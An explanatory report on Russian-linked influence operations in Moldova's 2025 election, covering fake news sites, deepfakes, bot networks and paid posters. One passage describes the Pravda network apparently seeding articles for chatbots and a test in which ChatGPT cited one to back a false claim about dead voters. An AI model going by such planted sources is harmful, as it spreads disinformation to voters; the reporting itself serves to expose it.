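# Russian-linked influence operations and their use of AI in Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election

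## What was at stake in the election, and what was Russia accused of planning?

Moldova held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. According to the Moldovan authorities and many outside investigators, actors linked to Russia had spent months running influence operations against the government. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public's opinions or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. The operations in Moldova relied on fabricated news videos, fake websites and networks of false social media accounts, with some of the material produced using AI. The governing pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) won 50.2 per cent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, keeping its majority.

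The main international observation mission came from the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the election-monitoring arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, together with three parliamentary delegations. ODIHR judged the election competitive but "marred by serious cases of foreign interference" in its final report, *Republic of Moldova, Parliamentary Elections, 28 September 2025* (2026), and also criticised some decisions of the Moldovan authorities.

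### A country between Romania and Ukraine

Moldova has about 2.4 million inhabitants. Romania, a member of the EU and NATO, lies to the west, and Ukraine surrounds the rest of the country. Romanian is the official language. National minorities make up roughly 18 per cent of the population, but Russian is used more widely than that. For the 2024 votes, officials issued about 632,000 ballots in Russian and some 2.1 million in Romanian. Anyone trying to influence the whole electorate has to work in both languages.

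The EU made Moldova a candidate for membership in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. EU leaders agreed in December 2023 to open accession negotiations, which began in June 2024. The war brought high inflation and a steep rise in energy prices, and the public was discontented when the government campaigned on a pro-European programme in 2025.

Two regions, Transnistria and Gagauzia, complicated the election. Transnistria, a strip of land on the left bank of the river Nistru (Dniester), has been outside the government's control for over three decades and has Russian troops stationed in it. Residents with Moldovan citizenship may vote. In January 2025 Russian gas stopped reaching the region. Gazprom cited an unpaid debt that it put at more than $700 million, while Sandu accused Russia of causing the crisis to influence the coming election. Gagauzia, in the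 south, is an autonomous region of about 110,000 people where almost 95 per cent of voters opposed the EU amendment in 2024. In August 2025 a court sentenced its governor, Evghenia Guțul, to seven years in prison in a case about illegal Russian funding of a political party.

Moldovans abroad cast about 235,500 valid votes in the 2024 referendum, and 77 per cent of those votes supported EU membership, compared with only 45 per cent of votes at home. The diaspora therefore decided the outcome, and both camps knew this going into the 2025 election.

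### Why parliament mattered more than the presidency

President Maia Sandu, who founded PAS, was not on the ballot in 2025. But under Moldova's semi-presidential system, the president appoints a prime minister in consultation with parliament, and the government answers to parliament. If her opponents had won 51 of the 101 seats, a different government could have taken over the ministries, the budget and the EU negotiations while Sandu remained president.

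Removing the president is harder than forming a government. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile, wrote in *Russia steps up propaganda and disinformation in Moldova* that 51 deputies would be enough for impeachment. *WARNING* (2025), an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, cites a stricter constitutional rule: two-thirds of the deputies, or 68, must vote to indict, and the Supreme Court then decides. A pro-Russian majority could have formed a government with far fewer deputies.

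PAS had won 63 seats in 2021. Its main rival was the Patriotic Electoral Bloc, led by the former president Igor Dodon. The bloc consisted of Dodon's Socialists, Vladimir Voronin's Communists and two smaller parties, Heart of Moldova and Future of Moldova. All four parties favoured closer relations with Moscow. The Alternativa bloc, led by Chișinău's mayor, Ion Ceban, called itself pro-European but attacked PAS. Its opponents doubted that it was pro-European, partly because one of its leaders, Alexandr Stoianoglo, had run for president in 2024 with the Socialists' backing. Two populist parties, Renato Usatîi's Our Party and Vasile Costiuc's Democracy at Home, also had a chance of winning seats. Democracy at Home wants union with Romania.

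PAS presented the vote as an existential choice between the EU and the loss of sovereignty to Russia. Some opposition parties told ODIHR's observers that this framing helped the government by associating all its critics with Moscow.

The result was uncertain. Three days before the vote, ISW wrote that PAS might well lose its majority without any other party or bloc gaining one. It noted that many voters were undecided and that the polls did not cover the diaspora. The Insider added that only a handful of firms poll in Moldova and that many are politically biased. These weaknesses also make the effect of the influence operations hard to measure, because there is no reliable picture of opinion before they began.

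### The 2024 votes and Ilan Shor

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted in a presidential election and in a referendum on whether to write the goal of EU membership into the constitution. The amendment passed with 50.35 per cent, by 749,719 votes to 739,155. Sandu won the presidential run-off two weeks later with 55.35 per cent.

Moldovan investigators traced much of the interference in both votes to Ilan Shor, an oligarch and party leader who lives in Moscow. In April 2023 a Moldovan court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for fraud and money laundering. Two months later the Constitutional Court banned his party, which had won six seats in 2021. Shor kept organising from Russia through a series of new parties and a bloc called Victory. ISW noted that on 4 September 2025 he appeared in public with Vladimir Putin and the head of Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank, at the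 opening of an office of the payments company A7. Shor and the bank own A7 together.

In a video posted in September 2024, Shor openly offered to hire "ambassadors" through an automated Telegram account for 500 lei (about €26). He promised more pay for further tasks and a bonus of 5,000 lei if most people in their area voted against the referendum. Police uncovered the rest of the scheme. According to police figures cited in ODIHR's *Republic of Moldova, Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), the network had 130 leaders and more than 50,000 activists, and over 80,000 people received between 800 and 1,500 lei to vote as instructed. The police estimated the transfers through Promsvyazbank at $39 million in two months. They later counted more than 138,000 accounts and transactions.

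Those numbers are large compared with the referendum margin of 10,564 votes. But they don't show how many votes the money changed, because some recipients would have voted no anyway and others could take the payment and vote as they liked. Sandu said there had been an attempt to buy 300,000 votes. EU spokesman Peter Stano accused Russia and its proxies of "unprecedented interference and intimidation" (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *European Union accuses Russia of unprecedented interference in Moldovan elections*, 2024). ODIHR's observers found credible evidence of foreign interference, but attributed the claim that it was linked to Russia to the Moldovan authorities and others they had interviewed. They also reported active disinformation efforts, misuse of public resources on the government's side and television coverage that favoured Sandu.

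### The plan that Bloomberg described

On 22 September 2025, six days before the election, Bloomberg reported that it had seen internal documents from Putin's presidential administration. The documents set out a strategy, which officials had completed in the spring, to first damage PAS in the election and ultimately remove Sandu from power.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN gave a detailed summary in *Russia developed a plan to interfere in Moldova's elections*. The plan had four main strands:

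- recruiting Moldovans abroad, including in Russia, and paying for them to travel and vote at polling stations in the EU and elsewhere;
- organising disruptive protests, with young men from sports clubs and criminal groups to provoke violence;
- a disinformation campaign on Telegram, TikTok and Facebook, and through call centres and traditional media, in both Romanian and Russian, with Sandu cast as a foreign puppet leading the country into poverty and war;
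- using compromising material to put pressure on public officials.

The planners had prepared protests for either result. Demonstrators would demand Sandu's resignation if PAS lost and call the result tainted if it won. Online posts about a rigged vote would therefore have been useful to the planners even if they changed no votes.

Bloomberg could not confirm that Russia was carrying out the plan, though two European officials told its reporters that Russia was "almost certain" to intend most of it. Parts of the plan match what others found separately. BBC reporters working undercover joined a network that paid people to post against the government, and Moldovan prosecutors announced on the day of Bloomberg's report that young Moldovans had travelled to Serbia for training in provoking disorder. The Kirill Parubets Center, which analysed the Kremlin's activities for The Insider, cited unnamed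 sources who said that the Kremlin official Sergey Kiriyenko had demanded two or three protests a week, initially with at least 300 people each. These matches make the documents more believable as a guide to what Russian officials wanted. The use of compromising material is much harder to verify, since neither the blackmailer nor the official under pressure has a reason to talk.

Estimates of Russia's spending are even less certain. Sandu estimated that Russia spent about €150 million, or 1 per cent of Moldova's GDP, on the 2024 votes, and European officials told Bloomberg that the budget for 2025 was probably similar. These totals include bribes and payments to protesters, so they do not measure spending on online content.

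### What Moscow and the Moldovan opposition replied

The Kremlin did not comment on the documents themselves, according to TVP World, a Polish English-language channel, but it has denied the general accusation every time. In October 2024 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that it "categorically rejects" the charge, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Denies Meddling in Moldova’s Upcoming Election* (2024). On 30 July 2025 Sandu warned of "unprecedented interference" and of about €100 million being moved through cryptocurrencies. Peskov replied that this was untrue and that Russia does not interfere in other countries' affairs. Radio Moldova's *Reactions after SSC meeting* reported both his reply and that of Dodon, who accused Sandu of treating dissent as a "thought crime". The Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, was still calling such accusations lies in October 2026,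 according to *Мария Захарова назвала обвинения президента Молдавии в адрес России враньём* by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва.

After the vote, Peskov in turn accused Moldova of denying "hundreds of thousands" of its citizens in Russia a vote by opening only two polling stations there, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Claims Moldova Barred Hundreds of Thousands From Voting in Russia* (2025). ODIHR recorded far fewer voters who had registered in advance from Russia: 13,000, up from 1,125 a year earlier. Some people told the observers that campaigners for more polling stations might have engineered the increase. But ODIHR did question the election commission's impartiality over its decisions to open fewer polling stations than before in some countries and for voters from Transnistria.

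### Why the effort went to social media

Social networks are the main source of information for most Moldovans. ODIHR cited a survey in which 89 per cent of respondents used social media. Of those users, 69 per cent used Facebook daily, 53 per cent YouTube, 45 per cent TikTok and 30 per cent Instagram. Telegram, a messaging app with public channels, is also widely used for politics.

The platforms are also convenient for a foreign operator because they are all run from outside Moldova and Moldovan law barely regulates online campaigning. Moldovan officials told ODIHR that they had little bargaining power with them because the country's market is so small.

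Most of what investigators found in Moldova was coordinated inauthentic behaviour or deepfakes. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who directs them. The term describes how accounts behave, so it can apply to a network even if every post is true or ordinary opinion. ODIHR's monitors saw groups of newly created accounts post both disinformation and legitimate, if intemperate, views. A *deepfake* is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. ODIHR used the word for a video promising that the price of gas would fall by half in September. Much AI-made propaganda, such as machine-written posts or a synthetic voice reading a script over stock footage, does not fit this definition.

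The EU and the G7 call influence operations run from abroad *foreign information manipulation and interference*, or FIMI. ODIHR found that Moldovan law and police guidelines had no criteria for identifying FIMI or coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and no agreed definition of disinformation. Several agencies separately flagged posts and accounts.

### How investigators decide who is behind an operation

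Attribution is a judgement, held with a stated degree of confidence, about who is behind an operation. Evidence that a network repeats Russian state messages is enough to call it "Russian-aligned". Showing that someone runs it from Russia takes more evidence, and showing that the Kremlin ordered it takes more still. News reports often make the last claim when the evidence supports only the first.

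The most concrete evidence is technical, such as a website's registration records, the servers it uses and the location of an account's administrators. In the spring of 2025, according to The Insider, data from TgStat, a service that tracks Telegram channels, showed that people in Russia were administering a set of channels that were named after Moldovan districts and posted AI-generated messages. Such evidence shows where people are, but they may be working for someone else. TikTok, for example, linked some of the fake engagement in the Moldovan campaign to probable commenters for hire in Bangladesh, who presumably did not devise the strategy.

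Financial records can close that gap. Payments through Promsvyazbank connect people in Moldova to a Russian state bank and to Shor, although a bank transfer rarely shows who chose the message. Patterns of behaviour, such as accounts created in the same week, identical text posted within minutes or a video template familiar from an earlier campaign, are easier to collect from outside. They are also easier to misread, since other groups can copy a style and sincere supporters repeat one another's slogans. Defectors, undercover reporters and people who leak documents come closest to showing intent, but a recruit usually knows only the person giving the orders, and a written plan may never be carried out. The strongest attributions combine several of these kinds of evidence.

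When analysts write "high confidence", they mean that several good sources agree and that their argument rests on few assumptions. The phrase does not mean certainty, and analysts trained in intelligence work distinguish it from likelihood. "Almost certain", the phrase Bloomberg's two officials used, expresses likelihood. American intelligence standards reserve it for a probability of at least 95 per cent, but it is unclear whether the officials meant it that strictly. Courts apply their own standards. In September 2025 Moldova's Supreme Court of Justice upheld the suspension of one party based on intelligence that Shor's organisation had financed it. Because the suspension was provisional, the judges required only that the claim be plausible and the danger serious, a lower standard than for a criminal conviction.

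## How did the fake news reports and websites work, and what did AI add?

Most of the fabricated news about Moldova came from a few operations that researchers already knew from elections elsewhere. The widest count comes from the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which G7 governments and their partners track foreign influence operations. Between November 2024 and October 2025, its members, in consultation with the Moldovan government, recorded more than 450 pieces of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) aimed at the country and its election, and linked them with high confidence to known Russian operations.

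The monitoring had three phases. Up to August 2025, Operation Overload produced more than half of the Russian-aligned content. In August and September, Operation Undercut produced more than half, but Storm-1516 reached the largest audience with less content. In the last phase, from September to October, activity peaked on the weekend of the vote. The shares are based on pieces of content, so a video with no views counts the same as one with five million.

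### Operation Overload

Overload, also called Matryoshka or Storm-1679, makes short videos and images that carry the branding of real news outlets, universities and research groups. Its first large wave about Moldova came in the spring of 2025, around the time parliament set the election date. According to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka disinfo network targets Moldova*, the wave consisted of ten videos and a fake cover of the French magazine La Tribune. Four of the videos imitated media outlets and six posed as academic lectures. Antibot4Navalny, a collective that tracks Russian bots and gave The Insider the material, knew of only one earlier Overload fake about the country.

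NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted 39 false stories between mid-April and mid-July. They imitated 23 outlets, including the BBC, The Economist and Vogue, according to *Russia's Latest Target* (Maitland, Roache and Lee, 2025). One video with a BBC logo claimed that Sandu had helped a secret mistress steal $24 million. Another used the logo of the American Psychological Association to call her a drug addict. The 39 stories drew nearly 2 million views on Telegram, and five of them accounted for almost 1.5 million.

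The fakes usually appeared first on Russian Telegram channels. Automated accounts then reposted them on a larger network and tagged journalists and fact-checkers in replies, according to Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025). From late May the operators also used TikTok. Much of the apparent popularity was artificial. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, describes two bot networks on X in *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025). One made all its reposts within the same minute, and the other reposted once a minute for hours. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. ISD found little genuine engagement with the posts about Moldova.

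Overload also emails its fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to verify the stories. *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish software company CheckFirst with the non-profit Reset Tech, recorded over 700 such emails since September 2024. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's article for WIRED, puts the figure at up to 170,000 emails to more than 240 recipients, which is roughly the total if each of the 700 went to every recipient. Maitland and colleagues noted that in May 2025 the emails mentioned Sandu 75 times, Emmanuel Macron 28 times and Volodymyr Zelensky 22 times.

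The emails take up fact-checkers' time and may also bring Overload publicity. Recorded Future's analysts think Overload very likely reaches more people through articles debunking its fakes than through its own posts. ISD therefore advises researchers to write about the operation only when a fake gains a real audience, the tactics change or a large dataset shows something useful. But voters who see a fake may then find no correction.

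On 8 July Overload began posting deepfakes of the government spokesman, Daniel Vodă. The operators added AI-generated audio to genuine press material so that Vodă seemed to rebut corruption "investigations" that Overload had invented. Someone who saw only the denial could easily conclude that the investigation was real.

There is less evidence about who runs Overload than about how it works. ISD recognises its accounts by signs such as their creation dates, stolen logos and contact with suspected bots, none of which shows who employs the operators. ISD calls the operation Russian-aligned and the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism calls it Russian state-aligned, but neither names an organisation behind it. gnidaproject's newsletter on Russian operations, *Disinformation update*, cites Antibot4Navalny data showing that Overload nearly stopped posting about Moldova within days of the vote. This timing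 suggests that the election was the target. Cristo (2026) reported in *A Week in Operations* that Overload was attacking candidates in the French presidential race in August 2026.

### Operation Undercut

Undercut aimed mainly at Moldovans. Its short videos, mostly in local languages, focused on inflation, failing farms, the danger of war and claims that PAS would rig the election. In June 2025 Recorded Future found at least four TikTok accounts that posed as Moldovans or other Romanian speakers. One, "Bella Popescu", claimed to be a photographer and film editor, and one of its posts, which called on Sandu to resign, drew more than 113,000 views.

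Characters named Aisha, Elena and Marcus narrated some of the videos. Recorded Future judged that they were very likely avatars from VEED, a commercial video service whose synthetic presenters read a script. About 70 accounts on another social network posted the same material at the same time. They wrote in Romanian under Indian and Bangladeshi names, and after the platform suspended them, accounts with Western names replaced them. These accounts often got little more than 100 views per post, while the TikTok videos regularly got thousands.

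Undercut's main strength was its ability to replace lost networks. Its dedicated X network for Moldova went down on 22 September, six days before the vote, and the operators launched a new one within 24 hours. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism had seen them do this before. It also found that the operation never generated significant engagement, despite its volume.

Undercut's attribution is more specific than Overload's. Recorded Future concluded that the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, had almost certainly run Undercut since at least December 2023. In earlier campaigns, the accounts had posted during Moscow office hours and gone quiet on major Russian holidays. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism also links the operation to the agency and to two other Russian organisations, Structura and ANO Dialog.

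### Storm-1516 and the cloned magazine

Storm-1516, also called CopyCop, plants an invented story on a website made for the purpose and then has influencers spread it. Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues followed this method site by site in *Still marching on(line)*, a joint investigation by several research groups. A typical site was EU Files, whose domain dates from 31 July 2025. Within six days it had published around 200 articles on the same topics as outlets such as the BBC and Euronews, under the names of journalists from the Romanian outlet Digi24. The only original article claimed that PAS politicians had sold off Moldova's electricity in exchange for a €15 million donation, and it came with a video narrated by text-to-speech software. On 4 August at least 30 X accounts posted the story within a few hours. The site stopped publishing a day later.

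The clone of the celebrity magazine *OK!* worked the same way. Its operators registered the domain on 28 July, filled the site with rewritten articles, and two days later published a story under a real reporter's name. The story claimed that Sandu, who has no children, was buying sperm from gay celebrities such as Ricky Martin and Elton John. In September they copied PAS's campaign website and added a page of fake promises, including a higher retirement age and conscription for women.

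Researchers disagreed about who made the *OK!* clone. WatchDog.MD (2025), a Moldovan think tank, suspected Doppelgänger, a Russian network that has cloned European news sites since 2022. The think tank relied on a report that whoever set up the domain had used an encrypted Proton email address, which is weak evidence because anyone can open one. Nazari and colleagues had a better case for Storm-1516, because the clone shared filler articles, timing and promoters with the other sites. Doppelgänger's confirmed part in the campaign was small. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism found an article and a video about the sentencing of Evghenia Guțul on a fake French-language site, each with about 30,000 views.

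Storm-1516 also built Romanian-language sites that posed as local news outlets. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism counted at least 45 new ones and believed they belonged to a wider network of over 250. Gnidaproject listed 175 Romanian and Moldovan domains. Of these, 75 clearly promoted Storm-1516's stories, while the purpose of the other 100 is less certain.

Storm-1516's audience was much larger than Overload's, at least by X's view counts. Two days before the election, Maitland, Lee and Roache (2025), in *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views*, counted 17.7 million views on X for Storm-1516's claims. Nazari and colleagues, who examined a different set of posts, found about 45 million. One false report, that Moldova had banned men aged 25 to 50 from leaving the country, drew 2.7 million views. Many of the viewers were probably not Moldovan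 voters, since most of the promoters wrote in English and some ran fan pages for Donald or Ivanka Trump. The posts also had few likes and comments for so many views, so the investigators suspected that bots had inflated the figures.

Some of the material came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded in 2021. The EU imposed sanctions on it on 15 July 2025. It publishes long "investigations" that quote supposed experts, and friendly websites republish them, probably because platforms suppress links to the foundation's own site. On 1 July it claimed that a secret decree by Sandu allowed police to kill citizens with impunity, and it published a supposed copy. Recorded Future judged the document very likely to be a forgery because the president's website had no record of it and the header was off-centre.

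Recorded Future and others closely connect Storm-1516 with the foundation, which is openly Russian. Gnidaproject writes that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, directs Storm-1516, while the G7 Rapid Response Mechanism says only that the operation is Russian state-aligned. It is hard to find out who gives the orders by tracing the promoters. In one case, a screen recording showed that a promoter had received a video from an account called "Vladimir Putin News". Researchers traced the account to a blogger in Pakistan, but Gnidaproject thinks that he or she is also only an intermediary.

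### Portal Kombat and the dead voters

Portal Kombat, or the Pravda network, consists of at least 193 websites that automatically republish Russian state media and Telegram posts. Five days before the vote, Russia's foreign intelligence service falsely accused the EU and NATO of preparing to occupy Moldova, and the network's Moldovan and Romanian sites spread the accusation more than any other outlets. Hardly anyone reads these sites directly. Recorded Future reported that the main Moldovan site had published over 151,000 articles but, by one traffic estimate, had only 86 visits in April 2025. Its Telegram channel had 19 subscribers. Several researchers suspect that the articles are meant for search engines and chatbots, which may treat them as sources.

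In late May 2025, for example, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a fake Overload video with the BBC's logo. It claimed that 42 per cent of absentee ballots in Moldova's 2024 presidential election had been cast in the names of dead people. The video credited the investigative group Bellingcat and quoted its founder, Eliot Higgins, who told NewsGuard that all of it was fabricated. By the end of the month the video was also on Instagram, Facebook and X.

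In early June the Pravda network published four articles about the claim in English and Romanian. One included a screenshot of the video and said that a "neural network" had analysed the voting data with Bellingcat. In mid-June, 50 anonymous TikTok accounts posted videos about the claim within 24 hours, using near-identical phrases and the same hashtags in Russian and Romanian. The videos drew more than 50,000 views. NewsGuard did not establish who ran the accounts.

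In July, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT why 42 per cent of the absentee ballots had come from dead people. The response attributed the figure to "outdated voter lists" and the risk of fraud in absentee voting, and cited the Pravda article. It also described the analysis as "possibly linked to Bellingcat".

The question assumed the false claim was true, which made a false answer more likely, and Maitland and colleagues did not show that any voter had asked ChatGPT the same thing. Still, the test showed that a chatbot could use an article with almost no readers as evidence. In September, NewsGuard tested the largest chatbots on Storm-1516's claims about Moldova and got inaccurate answers more than a third of the time.

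### REST Media and Rybar

REST Media appeared in June 2025 as an anonymous English-language investigative site. It accused PAS of electoral corruption and portrayed the government's work against disinformation as censorship. Its articles reached few people until a commentator promoted one in a Romanian-language TikTok video, which other accounts reposted repeatedly. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* reports 3.1 million views, of which 2,340 came from Telegram and the rest from TikTok.

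DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit, connected REST to Rybar, a Russian military blog with over a million Telegram subscribers. One of Rybar's founders, Mikhail Zvinchuk, once worked for the Russian defence ministry's press service and is under EU sanctions. The best evidence was a file path left in several images on REST's website. It showed that they had been saved in a folder called "REST" inside another whose name began with "Rybar".

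The investigators also found that both sites used the Russian hosting service VK Cloud and had identical file-transfer settings. Only 12 of the 26,483 VK Cloud sites they examined used the same software, but all 12 had the same settings and one was a women's forum, so the match might come from a common template. Fifty-four images carried a UTC+3 time stamp, which DFRLab read as a sign of work in Russia, but Moldova, Romania and Ukraine were also on UTC+3 in April, when the images were made. The folder names are much stronger evidence than the settings or the time stamps.

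According to gnidaproject, REST then acknowledged in a public statement that Rybar had helped with infrastructure and media content and provided "practical assistance", but denied that Rybar had any editorial influence. Vesna Veizovic, a Serbian journalist whom DFRLab had named as an early promoter, later admitted in an interview that she had played an integral role in REST and confirmed Rybar's help. Rybar's involvement is therefore well established, but it remains unclear whether Rybar or anyone in the Russian government decided what REST published.

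Reset Tech also investigated REST and found technical links to Russia and payments to "engagement farms" in Africa that promoted its articles on X. The same report linked a network to Storm-1516. In the Associated Press story carried by Newsday, that link appears in the passage on spoof sites such as the *OK!* clone, not the passage on REST. Storm-1516's influencers promoted REST heavily, so gnidaproject at first suspected a common operator, but later concluded that this was unlikely. REST lost its domain around 31 October, moved to a new one the same day and kept publishing about Moldova.

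### What AI made, and what it did not

The evidence of AI use is clearest where investigators could name the tool or tell genuine material from synthetic, as with the Vodă deepfakes. Another example is a video in which Sandu raps in Russian about being an ineffective leader. AFP's *Russia-linked disinfo campaign targets Moldovan election* (2025) reports that it was made with Luma AI, a video generator, and Antibot4Navalny attributed it to Overload. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism also states without reservation that Undercut used AI-generated voices and images.

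In other cases, investigators have inferred the use of AI. Nazari and colleagues ran ten of the articles on EU Files through two AI detectors, which flagged all ten. Detectors make mistakes, but few newsrooms could rewrite 200 articles in six days without software. Recorded Future has found that Storm-1516 generates text for its websites with its own uncensored copies of Llama 3, an AI model from Meta. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism calls AI use only "likely" for many of Storm-1516's videos and for Portal Kombat's articles, most of which are copies. Reset Tech said that AI had generated all of REST's content, while DFRLab thought AI had probably generated the graphics but could not confirm which tools its makers had used. Context.ro's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova’s elections* describes 128 social media accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated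 clips.

Much of the deception needed no AI. Overload's operators edited screenshots of social media posts and changed the headlines on a real magazine cover. Storm-1516 copied the design of PAS's website, forged letters and decrees, and circulated videos, probably staged, of ballots being marked or burned. It also spread a supposed leaked recording of the speaker of parliament, Igor Grosu, but it is unclear from published accounts whether the voice was AI-generated or an actor's. The researchers Gilbert interviewed said the emails to fact-checkers were not written by AI either. On EU Files, software apparently wrote the harmless filler, while a person seems to have written the false story about PAS.

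AI's clearest contribution was volume. CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 different Overload items, on all subjects, in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025. They attributed the rise to free consumer AI tools, which let the operators turn one story into several videos and images. More staff or a larger budget could also have contributed. The extra output did not bring Overload a comparable audience. Storm-1516 got far more views with fewer items because influencers with large followings posted them.

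## Who ran the fake social media accounts, and what did platforms remove?

While the fake news sites were publishing, networks of fake accounts attacked PAS daily in Romanian and Russian. The best-documented network was made up of real Moldovans, whom the organisers called InfoLeaders. They posted under false names and took instructions from Russian-speaking supervisors on Telegram. Reporters from the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă and from the BBC separately infiltrated the network and recorded the instructions as well as the posts.

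### Inside the InfoLeaders network

Natalia Zaharescu of Ziarul de Gardă went undercover among Shor's activists in 2024 and published what she found, but her alias, "Irina Zahar", stayed in the activists' database. On 7 November 2024, four days after the presidential run-off, the office of Shor's Victory bloc phoned "Irina" and offered her free training in social media. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army* (2025) describes the four months that followed.

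The training took place in a Telegram group that had 55 members at first. The supervisors, known as curators, posted video tutorials during the day and usually held an audio call at about 8 p.m. They taught recruits to hide their phone numbers, use VPNs and open "work accounts" under pseudonyms, with enough personal content to look genuine. One curator, Adam, advised each recruit to have three accounts they would not mind losing. Another, Asea Albertovna, told recruits to target elderly people, who vote most, and to play on their fears. A second group, which opened in December, grew to about 500 people.

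The first exercises tested whether recruits would do as they were told. For the New Year they filmed themselves dancing to a set tune, with slogans such as "gas for one leu", and the curators promised iPhones to the ten people with the most views. Adam talked of 300 to 400 people posting the same video, but DFRLab's *Paid to post* found only 22 to 27 posts for each hashtag. In January the curators tested how quickly recruits would post a message supporting a woman whom Sandu was suing. When an order to attack Chișinău's mayor, Ion Ceban, caused some grumbling, Adam replied that this was not "an enthusiasts' club".

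In February 2025 the curators invited the most reliable recruits to become InfoLeaders. Members registered through a Telegram bot. Each week they had to publish at least three original posts on a set topic, and one about a hobby to make the account look real. They sent the links to the bot so that the curators could check their work and calculate their pay. Adam said the project should become a bot farm whose members would look like unconnected people.

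Asea Albertovna recommended disguising the posts by rewording them with ChatGPT so that no two were identical. But the hashtags had to be copied exactly, and the curators admitted to misspelling them on purpose to track how far a campaign had spread. Later they mostly used generic tags such as "Moldova", which made the coordination harder to see.

### The promised pay and the slanted poll

The BBC's reporter joined the network through a link from an informant and was invited, along with 34 other people, to secret online seminars. Radio Moldova's *Russia-funded network bribing Moldovans in election interference plot, BBC finds* reports that a coordinator called Alina Juk offered the reporter 3,000 lei (about $170) a month to post on TikTok and Facebook until the election. The money was to come through Promsvyazbank, according to *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2025), a bulletin from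 the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). The trainers here also taught participants to use ChatGPT, but warned that posts would stop looking "organic" if they used it too much.

Juk also offered the reporter 200 lei an hour, in cash, to survey people in Chișinău about how they would vote. The organisers taught recruits how to influence the answers and asked them to secretly record anyone who supported the pro-Russian opposition. Juk explained that if PAS won, the recordings could be used as proof that the result was false. Early poll results showing PAS losing had already appeared online under the name of a nonexistent organisation. The poll fits the plan Bloomberg described, in which protesters would call a PAS victory tainted.

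DFRLab found 797 posts from the network that mentioned polls. One account twice published results under the brand "For Honest Elections", an initiative reportedly coordinated by a member of Evrazia, Shor's non-profit organisation. A third newsroom, the Moldovan outlet NordNews, also came across the initiative. Its editor, Yulianna Volkova, told a conference that her team had placed a woman in Evrazia's training courses, which began in May 2025 and accepted teenagers from age 16. The woman worked on the polling with a "For Honest Elections" curator called Alina Juk, according to InternetUA's *Російський вплив у Європі* (2026). Two newsrooms met a curator of that name doing the same work, which is good evidence that Evrazia was behind the poll.

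The evidence that people in Russia directed the InfoLeaders is also strong. One curator's Telegram account used a Russian phone number, and the curators asked members for their Promsvyazbank account numbers. The BBC recorded Juk asking for money from Moscow. In a separate case, police said suspects in a raid on 18 September had been taking orders on Telegram from "curators in the Russian Federation".

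The source of the money is less clear. Adam told the InfoLeaders that Moscow, not the Victory bloc, was paying them, but Shor lives in Moscow, so this could mean him, the Russian state or both. The two undercover reports also provide stronger evidence of promised pay than of actual payments. The curators removed Zaharescu from the group on 13 March, a few days after she gave them her account details, and she never received any money. Neither Shor nor Evrazia responded to the BBC's findings.

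### What 55 million views mean

By August the network had recruited about 200 InfoLeaders, though not all were active. DFRLab collected data from 253 accounts, which is plausible if some members ran several, as Adam had advised. It identified the accounts by how often they posted, their posting patterns and how closely their messages matched the curators' instructions. Some sincere opponents of PAS could meet those criteria, so a few of the 253 accounts may not belong to the network. At least 173 accounts were on TikTok, 59 on Facebook and 16 on Instagram. DFRLab did not assign the remaining five to a platform.

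These accounts published 28,708 posts, which received 55.4 million views and 2.2 million likes. Radio Moldova attributes all the views to TikTok, but DFRLab's total covers all three platforms. The BBC had a shorter list of 90 TikTok accounts, with 23 million views since January.

The posts averaged about 1,930 views each, but the typical post probably got fewer, since a few popular videos can raise the mean a great deal. The total of 55 million views doesn't show how many people saw the posts, because someone who scrolls past ten of the videos adds ten views. It equals about 23 views per resident of Moldova, but some people will have seen hundreds of these posts and others none, and some viewers were presumably abroad. Some of the views also came from the network's own members, because the curators told them to like, share and comment on one another's posts.

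Even a count of real viewers would not show what they thought of the posts. Researchers from IRSEM, a French military research institute, did fieldwork in Gagauzia in the summer of 2025. IRSEM's *The Last Mile of Russian Interference* concludes that the appeal of pro-Russian narratives there depended not only on their circulation but also on people's feeling, justified or not, that they were politically and socially marginalised.

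### From Victory to Moldova Mare

The InfoLeaders attacked PAS far more than they promoted anyone. PAS appeared in 27 per cent of their posts and Sandu in 19 per cent. Other posts accused France of interfering in the election or warned of war. Activity on Facebook rose after Romania's presidential vote in May and peaked in late June. About 44 per cent of all the posts came between July and September.

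The party they supported changed during the campaign. They first supported the Victory bloc, although the curators wanted to hide the connection with Shor. When the election commission refused to register several parties affiliated with him, the curators moved at least some members to Moldova Mare ("Greater Moldova"), a party led by Victoria Furtună. The curators called her "the new friend" and told members to delete all traces of the Victory bloc from their profiles. DFRLab then found the same accounts boosting one another in support of Moldova Mare, with the same language and images.

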